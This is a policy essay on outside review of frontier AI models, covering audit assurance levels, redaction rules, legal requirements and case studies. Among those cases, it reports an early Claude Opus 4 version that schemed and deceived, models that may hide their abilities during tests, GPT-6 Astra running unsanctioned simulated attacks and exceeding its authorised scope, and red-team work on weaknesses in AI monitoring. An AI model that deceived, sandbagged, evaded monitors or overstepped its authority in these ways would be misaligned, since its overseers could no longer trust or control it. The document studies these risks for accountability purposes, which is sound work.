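In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report among the first audits to reach it. They acknowledged that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of 2026 and thought the top two levels might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

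METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic later that year had some features of AAL-2, but it concentrated on how much AI was speeding up research, whereas AAL-2 also involves testing safeguards. The reviews that lasted between three and eight days would probably not qualify even as AAL-1.

Cost is one reason to expect slow progress. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that do such reviews, so they stand to benefit if developers commission deeper ones. The estimated costs are still small for companies that spend billions on computing, and finding experts with enough time is probably harder than finding the money.

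### One hypothetical case under both schemes

Suppose a developer claims that its new Model X poses a very low risk of catastrophe. An outside reviewer gets two weeks of black-box access and no information about training, and finds no failures.

Under ISAE 3000, the reviewer might have to turn down the job before testing anything. Without suitable criteria for judging "very low risk", they can't treat the work as an assurance engagement. They must also decline if the developer's terms rule out access to training information and the reviewer expects this to prevent them from reaching a conclusion.

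Suppose instead that the developer has defined "very low" adequately and withholds the training information only after the work has begun. The reviewer then has to decide whether the gap is pervasive. It probably is, because training affects whether the model hides its abilities, recognises tests or has already seen the questions. Any of the clean results could therefore be misleading, and the reviewer should withdraw or disclaim. A disclaimer might read:

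> We were engaged to review the developer's statement that Model X poses a very low risk of catastrophe. We do not express a conclusion on this statement. We were able to query the model for two weeks, but we received no information about its training. We therefore could not tell whether its behaviour in our tests shows what it can or would do elsewhere.

Finding no failures doesn't make up for the missing evidence. The IAASB points out that accountants can have too little evidence for a conclusion even when they have found nothing wrong. A reviewer who had agreed to give reasonable assurance also couldn't switch to limited assurance just because there wasn't enough evidence.

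A narrower claim would allow a more helpful answer. Suppose the developer claims only that Model X completed none of 40 hacking tasks under published test conditions, and the reviewer repeats the tasks with the same result. The missing training information now matters much less, because the claim is only about what happened in those tests. The reviewer could give limited assurance:

> We spent two weeks testing, and repeated the 40 tasks under the published conditions. Based on this testing, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the developer misreported this result. Our testing gives substantially less assurance than a full examination would. We did not assess what Model X could do with other tools or instructions.

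An AI evaluator could copy this format, but it would have to meet all of ISAE 3000, including the rules on independence and quality control, before claiming to have followed the standard.

Under the AAL scheme, the reviewer falls slightly short of AAL-1. An AAL-1 audit typically lasts a few weeks, and the auditor receives the company's formal statements about how it trained the model. Brundage and colleagues describe these as typical conditions and not strict minimums, so a generous reviewer might still claim the label. Following their sample conclusion for AAL-1, a more careful one could write:

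> In two weeks of black-box testing, we found no evidence that Model X can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Our work fell short of AAL-1 because we received no information about training. We cannot rule out abilities that more skilled testers might bring out, or deliberate concealment by the developer. We draw no conclusion about the developer's other models or the company as a whole.

The disclaimer and the AAL opinion rest on the same evidence, but the disclaimer opens with a refusal to give an opinion, while the AAL opinion opens with a favorable finding. A developer could quote the first sentence of the AAL opinion accurately and still mislead readers. When the developer has made a broad safety claim, the disclaimer seems better because it makes clear that the reviewer has not endorsed that claim. The AAL opinion gives more detail about what the reviewer tested, which is more useful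 to someone who will read all of it.

### Borrowed labels and false precision

Reviewers of AI systems lack the settled rules that auditors follow, so if they borrow auditors' labels for levels of assurance, they may make a personal judgement look like a measurement.

The accountants' own rules support this objection. According to the IAASB, a conclusion without suitable criteria is open to individual interpretation and misunderstanding, and vague descriptions of expectations don't count as criteria. Giving limited instead of reasonable assurance doesn't solve the problem, since both need equally suitable criteria. Two reviewers could give "limited assurance" that a model's risk is "very low" when one means one in a thousand and the other one in a million.

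Another weakness of the AALs is that they don't show how likely an auditor was to find a problem. Accountants define their levels by the risk of error that remains, even if they can only judge it roughly. Brundage and colleagues define theirs largely by what goes into the audit, such as time, access and methods. More of these should make an audit more reliable, but nobody has measured by how much. The blue team in the sandbagging game still got most of its answers wrong after it gained more time and deeper access.

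Reviewers don't need settled criteria to describe the scope and limits of their work. They can report which version they tested, for how long, and what the developer refused to show them. The IAASB also lets accountants give assurance on one aspect of a subject if suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, though the report may need to make clear that it doesn't cover the rest. Accountants can use criteria written for a single job, as long as readers can see the criteria and the result isn't misleading. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example, was specific enough for METR to check the company's figures against it.

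This is a good reason to state limits, but not to use a phrase like "reasonable assurance" for a claim that nobody has defined. AI reviewers would gain more from the rule in ISA 705 than from the labels. Even without an agreed standard, a reviewer can judge whether the missing evidence could change one claim or the whole conclusion, and explain that judgement clearly.

### What evaluators think they should report

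SecureBio and the Canadian AI Safety Institute have both published lists of what an evaluator should disclose. SecureBio describes its own practices, which build on the AEF-1 standard. The Canadian institute's advice, in the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, is for evaluators in general. (The network brings together government bodies that work on AI measurement.)

Under both lists, evaluators should identify the version and settings they tested, explain their methods, report limitations and disclose conflicts of interest. They may also withhold details that could help someone cause harm. SecureBio adds a redaction summary, in which it states whether the removed material affects its conclusions.

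The Canadian institute puts more emphasis on interpreting results. It wants evaluators to explain why they ran a test and which uses of the model the test is meant to represent, since a test of ordinary users' questions may reveal little about use by a determined criminal. It also wants nearly every result to include a confidence interval. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The AAIMES Network post warns that if a second model gets 87 right, there may be no statistical reason to think it is better, because the two intervals overlap.

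SecureBio is more specific about access. It promises to report how long it had the model and, if its time or access was inadequate, how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. It also discloses whether it received funding and which of its tests it keeps private. The Canadian list has a general heading for limitations but no specific item for how long the evaluator had or whether the developer refused any requests.

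For a reviewer with partial access, SecureBio's additions are probably more important. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty that comes from asking a limited number of questions. It doesn't cover the possibility that the model was hiding its abilities or that four days were too few to bring them out, so a report could give a narrow interval around a badly misleading score.

Neither list includes a rule for when an evaluator should decline to give a conclusion. SecureBio comes closest by promising to say publicly when its access was too limited to assess some aspect of a model. An auditor with too little access would also have to decide whether the gap was serious enough to qualify or disclaim the opinion, and state that decision in the opinion's heading.

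## What a non-binding opinion changes before release

A developer that ignores a non-binding opinion breaks no law or contract. The opinion can still matter if the reviewer finds a mistake in the developer's analysis, shows that a safeguard doesn't work, or persuades the developer to wait. A published opinion also informs customers, investors and regulators, and a developer may listen more carefully if it expects them to read it.

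The effect of a warning depends on how far the developer trusts the reviewer. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious hazard at 3% and would delay the release if it rose above 10%. A reviewer whose tests catch half of all hazards then issues a warning. If the developer thinks the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, the chance of a hazard is now about 24% by Bayes' theorem, and the developer delays. If it thinks the reviewer flags 20% of harmless models, the chance is only about 7%, and it releases the model.

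In the second case the review can't change the decision, because a clean result would only make the developer more confident. A developer that wants to release also has an incentive to believe that reviewers raise too many alarms.

### Apollo's advice against Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version to customers or internally. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days after the release.

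Apollo's full opinion was less alarming than its advice, because it did not think the early version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Anthropic noted that most of Apollo's tests used system prompts telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", that none used an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt, and that the tests had artificial details such as toy company names. Anthropic still called the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

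Anthropic thought the main cause was that the early version obeyed harmful system prompts far too readily. It found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts. It didn't think this was the whole explanation, and it made several changes to the model's training before release.

Nobody ran Apollo's tests on the final version. Anthropic believed, based on similar scenarios of its own, that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use. Repeating Apollo's tests would have been a simple check on whether the problem Apollo reported was still there, though not a conclusive one, since a model can learn to behave well in familiar scenarios. Anthropic's reply also dealt only with the final model, although Apollo had advised against internal use of the early one.

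It is hard to tell how much Apollo's review influenced what Anthropic did before release. Anthropic wrote that the findings largely matched what it had already seen, so it might have made the same fixes anyway. The clearest effect was that the public learned outside experts had thought an earlier version unfit to deploy.

### METR's favourable opinion of GPT-5

METR started testing GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. METR could read the model's reasoning and had OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist. Sato, who worked on the evaluation at METR, wrote that OpenAI received an interim report on 1 August, six days before the release. That would have left little time to retrain the model.

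OpenAI had no need to change its plans for releasing GPT-5, because METR concluded that even further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose a risk through automating AI research or through "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. Since OpenAI would presumably have released GPT-5 without this opinion, the case doesn't show whether METR could have changed OpenAI's mind.

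The opinion had a clearer effect on the next review. In November 2025 METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by comparing it with GPT-5. METR found no changes to the model's design, training incentives or tools that mattered for these risks. It estimated the new model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, in line with the existing trend. On that basis it called the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

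Basing a second opinion on the first saves a lot of work, but a mistake in the first can carry over into the second. METR had warned in its progress report that extending its approach would take considerable work as models rapidly became more capable.

### What outsiders changed in the tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI planned to release the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model, so that anyone could download and modify it. A developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, so a mistake before such a release is unusually serious. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to test whether an attacker could raise it to "High", a capability threshold in OpenAI's safety policy.

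METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang examined this method as outside reviewers. According to the OpenAI model card, they saw a draft paper and non-public details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour. They also saw results from an earlier experiment on a different model, o4-mini. They did not repeat the work, because OpenAI thought few organisations outside the large developers had the infrastructure and expertise to do so.

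The review was well timed, because OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss-120b after receiving the recommendations, and the Frontier Model Forum advises that reviews of methods are most valuable early, while developers can still change their tests. But the remit was narrow. According to METR's summary of the review (2025), OpenAI wanted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the testing, and could be carried out in 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

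The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Adopted: corrected the test, re-ran the models and built a similar test from unpublished procedures |
| Train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA | Adopted: added procedures containing deliberate errors |
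| Separate refusals from real failures | Adopted: reported refusals before and after the fine-tuning |
| Set clear criteria for "High" | Partly adopted: described its general approach but did not publish thresholds |
| Give the model several attempts and keep the best one, on every test | Declined: had done this in some tests and expected little further gain |
| Stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is "High" | Declined: this would have left a major gap |
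| Measure what the open model adds where closed models refuse to help | Declined: closed models rarely refused on the harmless stand-in tasks |

ProtocolQA received so much attention because it could decide the result. OpenAI's o3 model was already close to the "High" threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If the test underestimated a model's abilities, OpenAI could have classed a dangerous model as safe to release.

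Seventeen of the recommendations came from METR. OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight, apparently because METR considered the recommendation on criteria only partly addressed. METR raised the issue of criteria again after the release. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. So the reviewers could improve the measurement, but they didn't know what result would have stopped the release.

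OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model was still below "High", and OpenAI released the weights in August 2025. The review had made the tests more likely to expose a dangerous model, but it gave neither METR nor the public a way to check how close this model had come to the "High" threshold.

### The UK institute's report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI reported in its system card that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

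Both statements could be true. OpenAI's evidence included a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, while the institute tested cyber behaviour. The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the institute used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The public version had those filters, and OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it flagged as high risk. So the institute's result is better evidence about Astra's tendencies than about what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

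Customers who wanted to compare the two accounts had to wait 25 days for the full report. They had some outside evidence before then, because *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) described findings from the institute and from Apollo Research the day after the launch. The dates don't show what OpenAI knew when it released Astra. A reviewer can give a developer its results privately and publish them weeks later. The advice could then still affect the release, but customers would get it too late to help them choose.

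Reviewers can sometimes publish without this delay. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the group's GPT-5 report to the day of the model's release. METR's report on Claude 3.7 came out more than five weeks after Anthropic released that model.

### Has outside advice ever stopped a release?

No developer has publicly said that it cancelled a release because of outside advice alone. The closest case is Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic repaired the model and released it without having Apollo test it again.

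Developers sometimes hold a model back after their own tests. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This case may not be typical, because OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful after a summer of serious incidents with its agents.

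Internal testers see a model earlier and for longer than outsiders do. They can ask the person who trained it about a strange result, and they may know the people who make the decision. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. By then, a company may have announced the model or promised it to customers.

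The public record probably understates what outsiders achieve. If a private warning persuaded a company to abandon a model, the company might never publish a system card that could mention the warning. Outside and internal evidence also often agree, as they did for Opus 4, so a company could honestly credit its own tests for a decision that outsiders had helped it make.

Reviewers can also prompt changes to safeguards without stopping a release. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. A specific weakness is easier to act on than a general warning because the developer can confirm and try to fix it without first agreeing with the reviewer about the overall risk.

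### Early neutral evaluation in the courts

Courts use non-binding opinions too. In early neutral evaluation, which the federal court for the Northern District of California developed in the 1980s, the court appoints an experienced lawyer to evaluate a civil case. The evaluator meets both sides before they have gathered all the evidence, hears a short version of each argument, and assesses each side's strengths and weaknesses. The parties can then settle or carry on. The judge who will hear the case doesn't learn the evaluator's opinion.

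Participants tend to like non-binding evaluation. Rosenberg and Folberg (1994), in *Alternative Dispute Resolution: An Empirical Analysis*, found that about two-thirds of participants in the California programme were satisfied and thought it worth the resources, though much depended on the individual evaluator.

The evidence that it changes outcomes is weaker. In *An Evaluation of Mediation and Early Neutral Evaluation Under the Civil Justice Reform Act*, a RAND study of programmes in several federal courts, Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues (1996) found no strong statistical evidence that the programmes shortened cases or reduced their cost, though cases in the programmes were more likely to end in a payment. A developer's praise for an outside review is similarly weak evidence that the review changed anything.

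AI review is similar in one respect, since both kinds of reviewer give a quick expert opinion on incomplete evidence and can correct someone who is too confident about their own case. A lawyer who has worked for one client for a year may need an outsider to point out the obvious weakness, and so may a team that has spent a year building a model.

But the evaluator's opinion in a court case gets much of its force from two features that AI review lacks. The first is an opposing side. Each side in a lawsuit has a reason to mention what the other leaves out, so the evaluator depends less on either of them. An AI reviewer gets most of the inside evidence from the developer, and nobody in the review represents the people whom the model might harm.

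The other is the trial that follows if the parties don't settle. A judge or jury will then impose a result, so an evaluator's opinion is useful as a forecast of it. A developer that rejects Apollo's advice faces no such trial. It might face a lawsuit or a scandal if something goes wrong, but that is much less certain and would come after the harm.

Keeping an evaluation private helps two parties negotiate frankly, and both still hear it. But private advice to an AI developer doesn't reach customers or the public, who carry much of the risk.

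### The FDA's advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. The agency's scientists first analyse the company's data. The agency and the company publish briefing papers and answer the committee's questions at a public meeting, and then the members vote. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes, though they are not binding. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found that the agency's actions matched 88% of votes at meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved 97% of the drugs that committees supported for initial approval and turned down 67% of those they opposed. In *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee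 Recommendations and Agency Actions*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the agency disagreed with 22% of recommendations from 2008 to 2015. In three-quarters of those disagreements, the FDA was more restrictive than its advisers.

The two studies seem to differ on which way the FDA leans, probably because they covered different years and counted decisions differently. Neither shows how often a committee changed the agency's decision. The FDA and its advisers look at much the same evidence, so they would often agree even if the agency never read the votes. The agency also chooses most of the questions it sends to committees, and it tends to ask about difficult cases.

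Public advice can matter even when an agency doesn't follow it. In November 2020, an FDA advisory committee voted on whether it was reasonable to treat the one favourable trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, as primary evidence that the drug worked. No member voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June. Three committee members resigned in protest, and the dispute led to years of scrutiny. The agency had to defend its decision against a recorded vote by experts who had seen the same data.

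The analogy with AI fails mainly because an FDA committee advises a regulator that can keep a drug off the market, while an AI reviewer usually advises the company that wants to sell the product. The FDA faces some criticism when it follows a committee's negative vote, but a developer that follows Apollo's advice could lose months of revenue and its lead over competitors. The FDA's high rate of agreement with its committees therefore gives little reason to expect developers to be as receptive.

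AI developers could still copy the procedure by publishing the reviewer's opinion before release, with a written explanation of any advice they chose not to follow. OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss when it explained why it had declined three urgent recommendations. That let METR show, in its own summary, where it still disagreed with OpenAI.

### What the law requires

As NPR reported, no law in force required third-party evaluations, but Illinois had already passed SB 315, which will require audits later. MINT Research describes the law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Two California bills from 2025 take different approaches, and the table describes them as they stood that year.

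| Measure | Who it covers | What it involves, and when | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it, for their most capable general-purpose models | An outside evaluation before release in the EU, with exemptions | The evaluator has no veto; the European Commission can fine developers for breaching the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | An independent compliance audit every year from 1 January 2028 | The developer must publish a summary |
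| California SB 813 | Developers that choose to apply | Certification by a private body that the state has approved | Certified developers would gain a defence against some injury and damage claims |
| California AB 1405 | People and firms that audit AI systems | Registration with the state, and rules on their conduct | Binds auditors; creates no duty for developers to hire one |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on safety practices | None in law |

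The EU Code comes closest to requiring a review before release, but signing it is voluntary. Signatories can follow the Code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, while other developers must show this another way. The Code exempts "similarly safe" models and developers that can't find an evaluator, which could excuse many releases if regulators interpret these exemptions broadly.

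The Illinois law is firmer about who needs an audit but doesn't tie the audit to a release, so a company could launch several models between annual audits. An auditor who checks compliance decides whether a developer has followed the rules, not whether a model is safe, so a developer that follows a weak safety plan might pass.

SB 813 would give developers a commercial reason to seek an outside opinion, since a certificate could help them in court. An unfavourable opinion could then hurt a developer more, though review would remain voluntary. But if a certifier missed a problem, the certificate could protect the company against people its model had harmed. AB 1405 covers auditors' conduct and would matter more if other laws created demand for audits.

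California also has a law in force, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers releasing a new model to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. A company can comply by disclosing that it used none.

### For and against binding review

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require third-party evaluations and to specify how extensive they should be. His argument fits the cases so far, in which each company judged a check on its own work. OpenAI decided which recommendations on gpt-oss were in scope, and Anthropic decided that Opus 4 did not need another round of Apollo's tests. Both decisions may have been right.

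A developer tends to accept more risk than the public would, because it gets most of the profit from an early release and bears only part of the losses from a disaster. Competition makes this worse, since a company that waits for a reviewer can lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a legal duty to wait would apply to both.

But binding review would need better tests. The illustrative test from earlier catches half of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 models were dangerous, a reviewer with a veto would stop 50 dangerous models and 45 harmless ones. If only 10 were dangerous, the reviewer would stop 5 dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones. That might still be worthwhile if a single disaster were bad enough, but companies would fight every refusal, and the reviewer could rarely prove that a given refusal was correct.

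The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives another reason for caution, which is that there are few qualified assessors. It wants developers to choose when and how deeply outsiders test, depending on the model and the risk. This position is self-interested, but the shortage is real. If the law required a full review of every release next year, developers might hire whoever was available.

A veto could also leave reviewers less informed. Anthropic told METR privately about flaws in one of its own experiments, although it didn't have to. A company might be less open with someone who could block its product, unless the law also punished it for hiding evidence. A veto over public release also would not affect models that staff already use inside the company.

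According to MINT Research, Apollo expects its proposed reviews of the training process to be cheaper for developers because they wouldn't delay a release. Developers would also learn of problems while there was still time to change the training, which could make even non-binding advice more useful.

The evidence for giving reviewers a veto is weak because nobody knows how often their tests are right. The evidence is much stronger for a binding procedure that leaves the decision with the developer. The law could set a minimum review period, require the developer to respond in writing before release, and require a new test when a reviewer has advised against an earlier version. Anthropic could still have released Claude Opus 4 under such a rule, but Apollo would have tested the final version first.

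## What the public is told: redactions and publication rights

A developer can show a reviewer almost everything but let them publish very little of it. Customers, investors and legislators then get an expert's conclusion without most of the evidence for it. In other cases, the reviewer publishes everything they saw, but the developer showed them very little. Readers need to know both how much the reviewer saw and how much they were allowed to publish, because a reviewer can have "high access" to evidence that no one else can check.

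Developers control publication in several ways. They can make redactions, removing passages from their own risk reports or from the reviewer's text before publication. Under publication review, they have the right to read the reviewer's text in advance and remove or block parts of it. With a veto, they can stop the reviewer from publishing at all. With a silent exit, they can leave a project partway through without the reviewer telling anyone.

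A reviewer can publish a redaction summary, as SecureBio promises to do, telling readers whether the developer removed anything and whether it mattered. The summary is useful only if the reviewer was free to give bad news. If reviewers may always mention redactions, a report that mentions none is probably complete, but if they have agreed to keep quiet about them, a heavily cut report can look the same as an uncut one.

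### Four tests of a redaction

METR considers four things when it judges a redaction: its scope, the justification for it, the balance of costs and benefits, and its materiality.

Scope is how much the developer removed and on what subjects. Justification is the reason for removing it. Protecting a trade secret or keeping attack instructions from criminals could be a good reason, but avoiding embarrassment would not. Balance is whether the harm prevented outweighs what readers lose. Materiality is whether the missing passage could change the conclusion.

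A redaction can be short and reasonable but still remove important safety information. If a developer deletes one sentence giving the share of attacks that its monitoring system misses, it can reasonably say that the figure would help an attacker. But if the safety argument depends on the monitoring, that sentence may be the most important one in the report. A much longer redaction, such as ten pages on the design of the company's computer network, might not matter at all.

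Whether a redaction is material also depends on the reader. If a redacted passage would raise the estimated chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%, a reviewer might call the risk "low" either way and describe the redaction as unimportant. An insurer, or someone who began with a higher estimate, might disagree. So a reviewer can truthfully state that no redaction affected their conclusions even when the redacted text would have changed a reader's.

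None of the tests applies to evidence that a developer never put in the document, so a report can have no redactions and still keep most of its evidence private. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But the argument relied substantially on private evidence, such as Anthropic's internal research tests and its survey of employees, which the risk report only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying material out.

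### METR's terms from 2025 to 2026

METR has worked under different terms on almost every project. The table compares five of them.

| Project | What METR could see | The developer's control over publication | What METR could tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | The risk report with and without redactions, and other private material | Anthropic removed a small amount of text from its own report and kept its checklist answers private | What sort of text was missing, and whether removing it was appropriate on balance |
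| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | The unredacted risk report and other private material | A general right of veto | METR discussed the redactions, of which the report had five marked ones |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies' best internal models, and private information about their use | No approval of the final text, but companies could redact private information or exit silently | Any redaction that METR thought highly relevant to its conclusions |
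| Pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, October 2026 | Internal code and documents, and some technical staff | METR agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Nothing independently of OpenAI |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data, and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |

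METR's publication rights did not improve steadily. In May it published without needing any company to approve the text, but a report that came out in October had the most restrictive rule on disclosing redactions. This is partly because METR did the work for that report in July and August, before the public argument about evaluators' independence began.

Redactions can also be trivial. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato listed what was missing: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report that OpenAI had received. He said none of these omissions affected METR's conclusions. Such a list is more useful than a bare assurance because readers can judge whether that kind of material might matter.

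The share of evidence that a developer redacts can mislead readers who don't know how much the reviewer saw. If one reviewer sees 10 documents and publishes them all, while another sees 100 and publishes 30, the second developer has withheld 70% of what its reviewer saw and the first has withheld nothing. Yet the second reviewer's readers get three times as many documents. They also get the opinion of someone who read the other 70, but the developer chose which 30 they would see.

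### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's assessment of "rogue deployments" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each company also shared private information about how its staff used and monitored AI and how quickly its models were improving.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, told them it was only a notice, and made minor edits in response to correct errors or add information.

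METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports to companies for approval. It also said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and explained why in unusual detail.

Any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of private information. All four companies named in the report stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth began the process and left. A company that expected a bad review would have had the strongest reason to leave, so the ones that stayed may make the industry look better than it is. The right to leave could also affect the review even if no company used it, since METR knew that a company might leave if pressed too hard.

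The rule on redactions was loose too. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the removed information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark where they were. METR states in its redaction summary that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions, but that can be true even if the report has many unmarked gaps.

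METR also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This is normal editing, and it would bias the report only if METR kept flattering claims that were just as weak, which readers can't check. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is little help in judging which is safest.

According to METR, these choices came partly from its need for good working relationships with the companies. That need influenced the offer of a silent exit and METR's relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and the fact that it disclosed these compromises itself is some reason to believe it. It expects rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months and tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. It wants clearer standards for what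 companies should disclose to the assessor and the public.

### Two projects at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research accepted other compromises when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report.

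The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. A redaction summary can't easily show changes of emphasis, because they can alter the reader's impression without removing any facts. For example, a finding moved from the opening paragraph to an appendix is still in the report, but far fewer people will read it.

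METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting were influenced by a worry that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. That worry is reasonable when nobody can compel a developer to accept an investigation, but it means the public read a version written partly with OpenAI's future cooperation in mind.

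The terms of the monitoring pilot were stricter. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The two nonprofits could not independently disclose any redactions.

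There is a clear reason to keep much of the full report private, since a detailed account of a monitoring system's weaknesses could help someone evade it. That risk does not explain why the reviewers couldn't say whether OpenAI had cut anything from the summary, because a sentence such as "OpenAI removed technical details that did not affect our conclusions" would barely help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

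### The October dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had privately been asking for something quite different.

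Two people familiar with the talks said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. With so few qualified reviewers, the second restriction could weaken reviews, because a reviewer who knows only one company has nothing to compare it with. By 8 October, one of the sources said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

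Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new firms, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it.

OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. In September it had also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and should disclose methods and conflicts of interest. The monitoring pilot did not meet this standard on redactions, although METR and Redwood had finished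 their work on the pilot before OpenAI described its terms.

Reuters also saw a contract between a developer and an evaluator that can stop the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but they cause more trouble in safety reviews because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method makes models more capable and also more deceptive, a reviewer can hardly explain the danger without describing the method.

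In September, evaluators published a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research. On 14 October, METR published a statement of its approach. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR wanted private interviews with developers' staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access.

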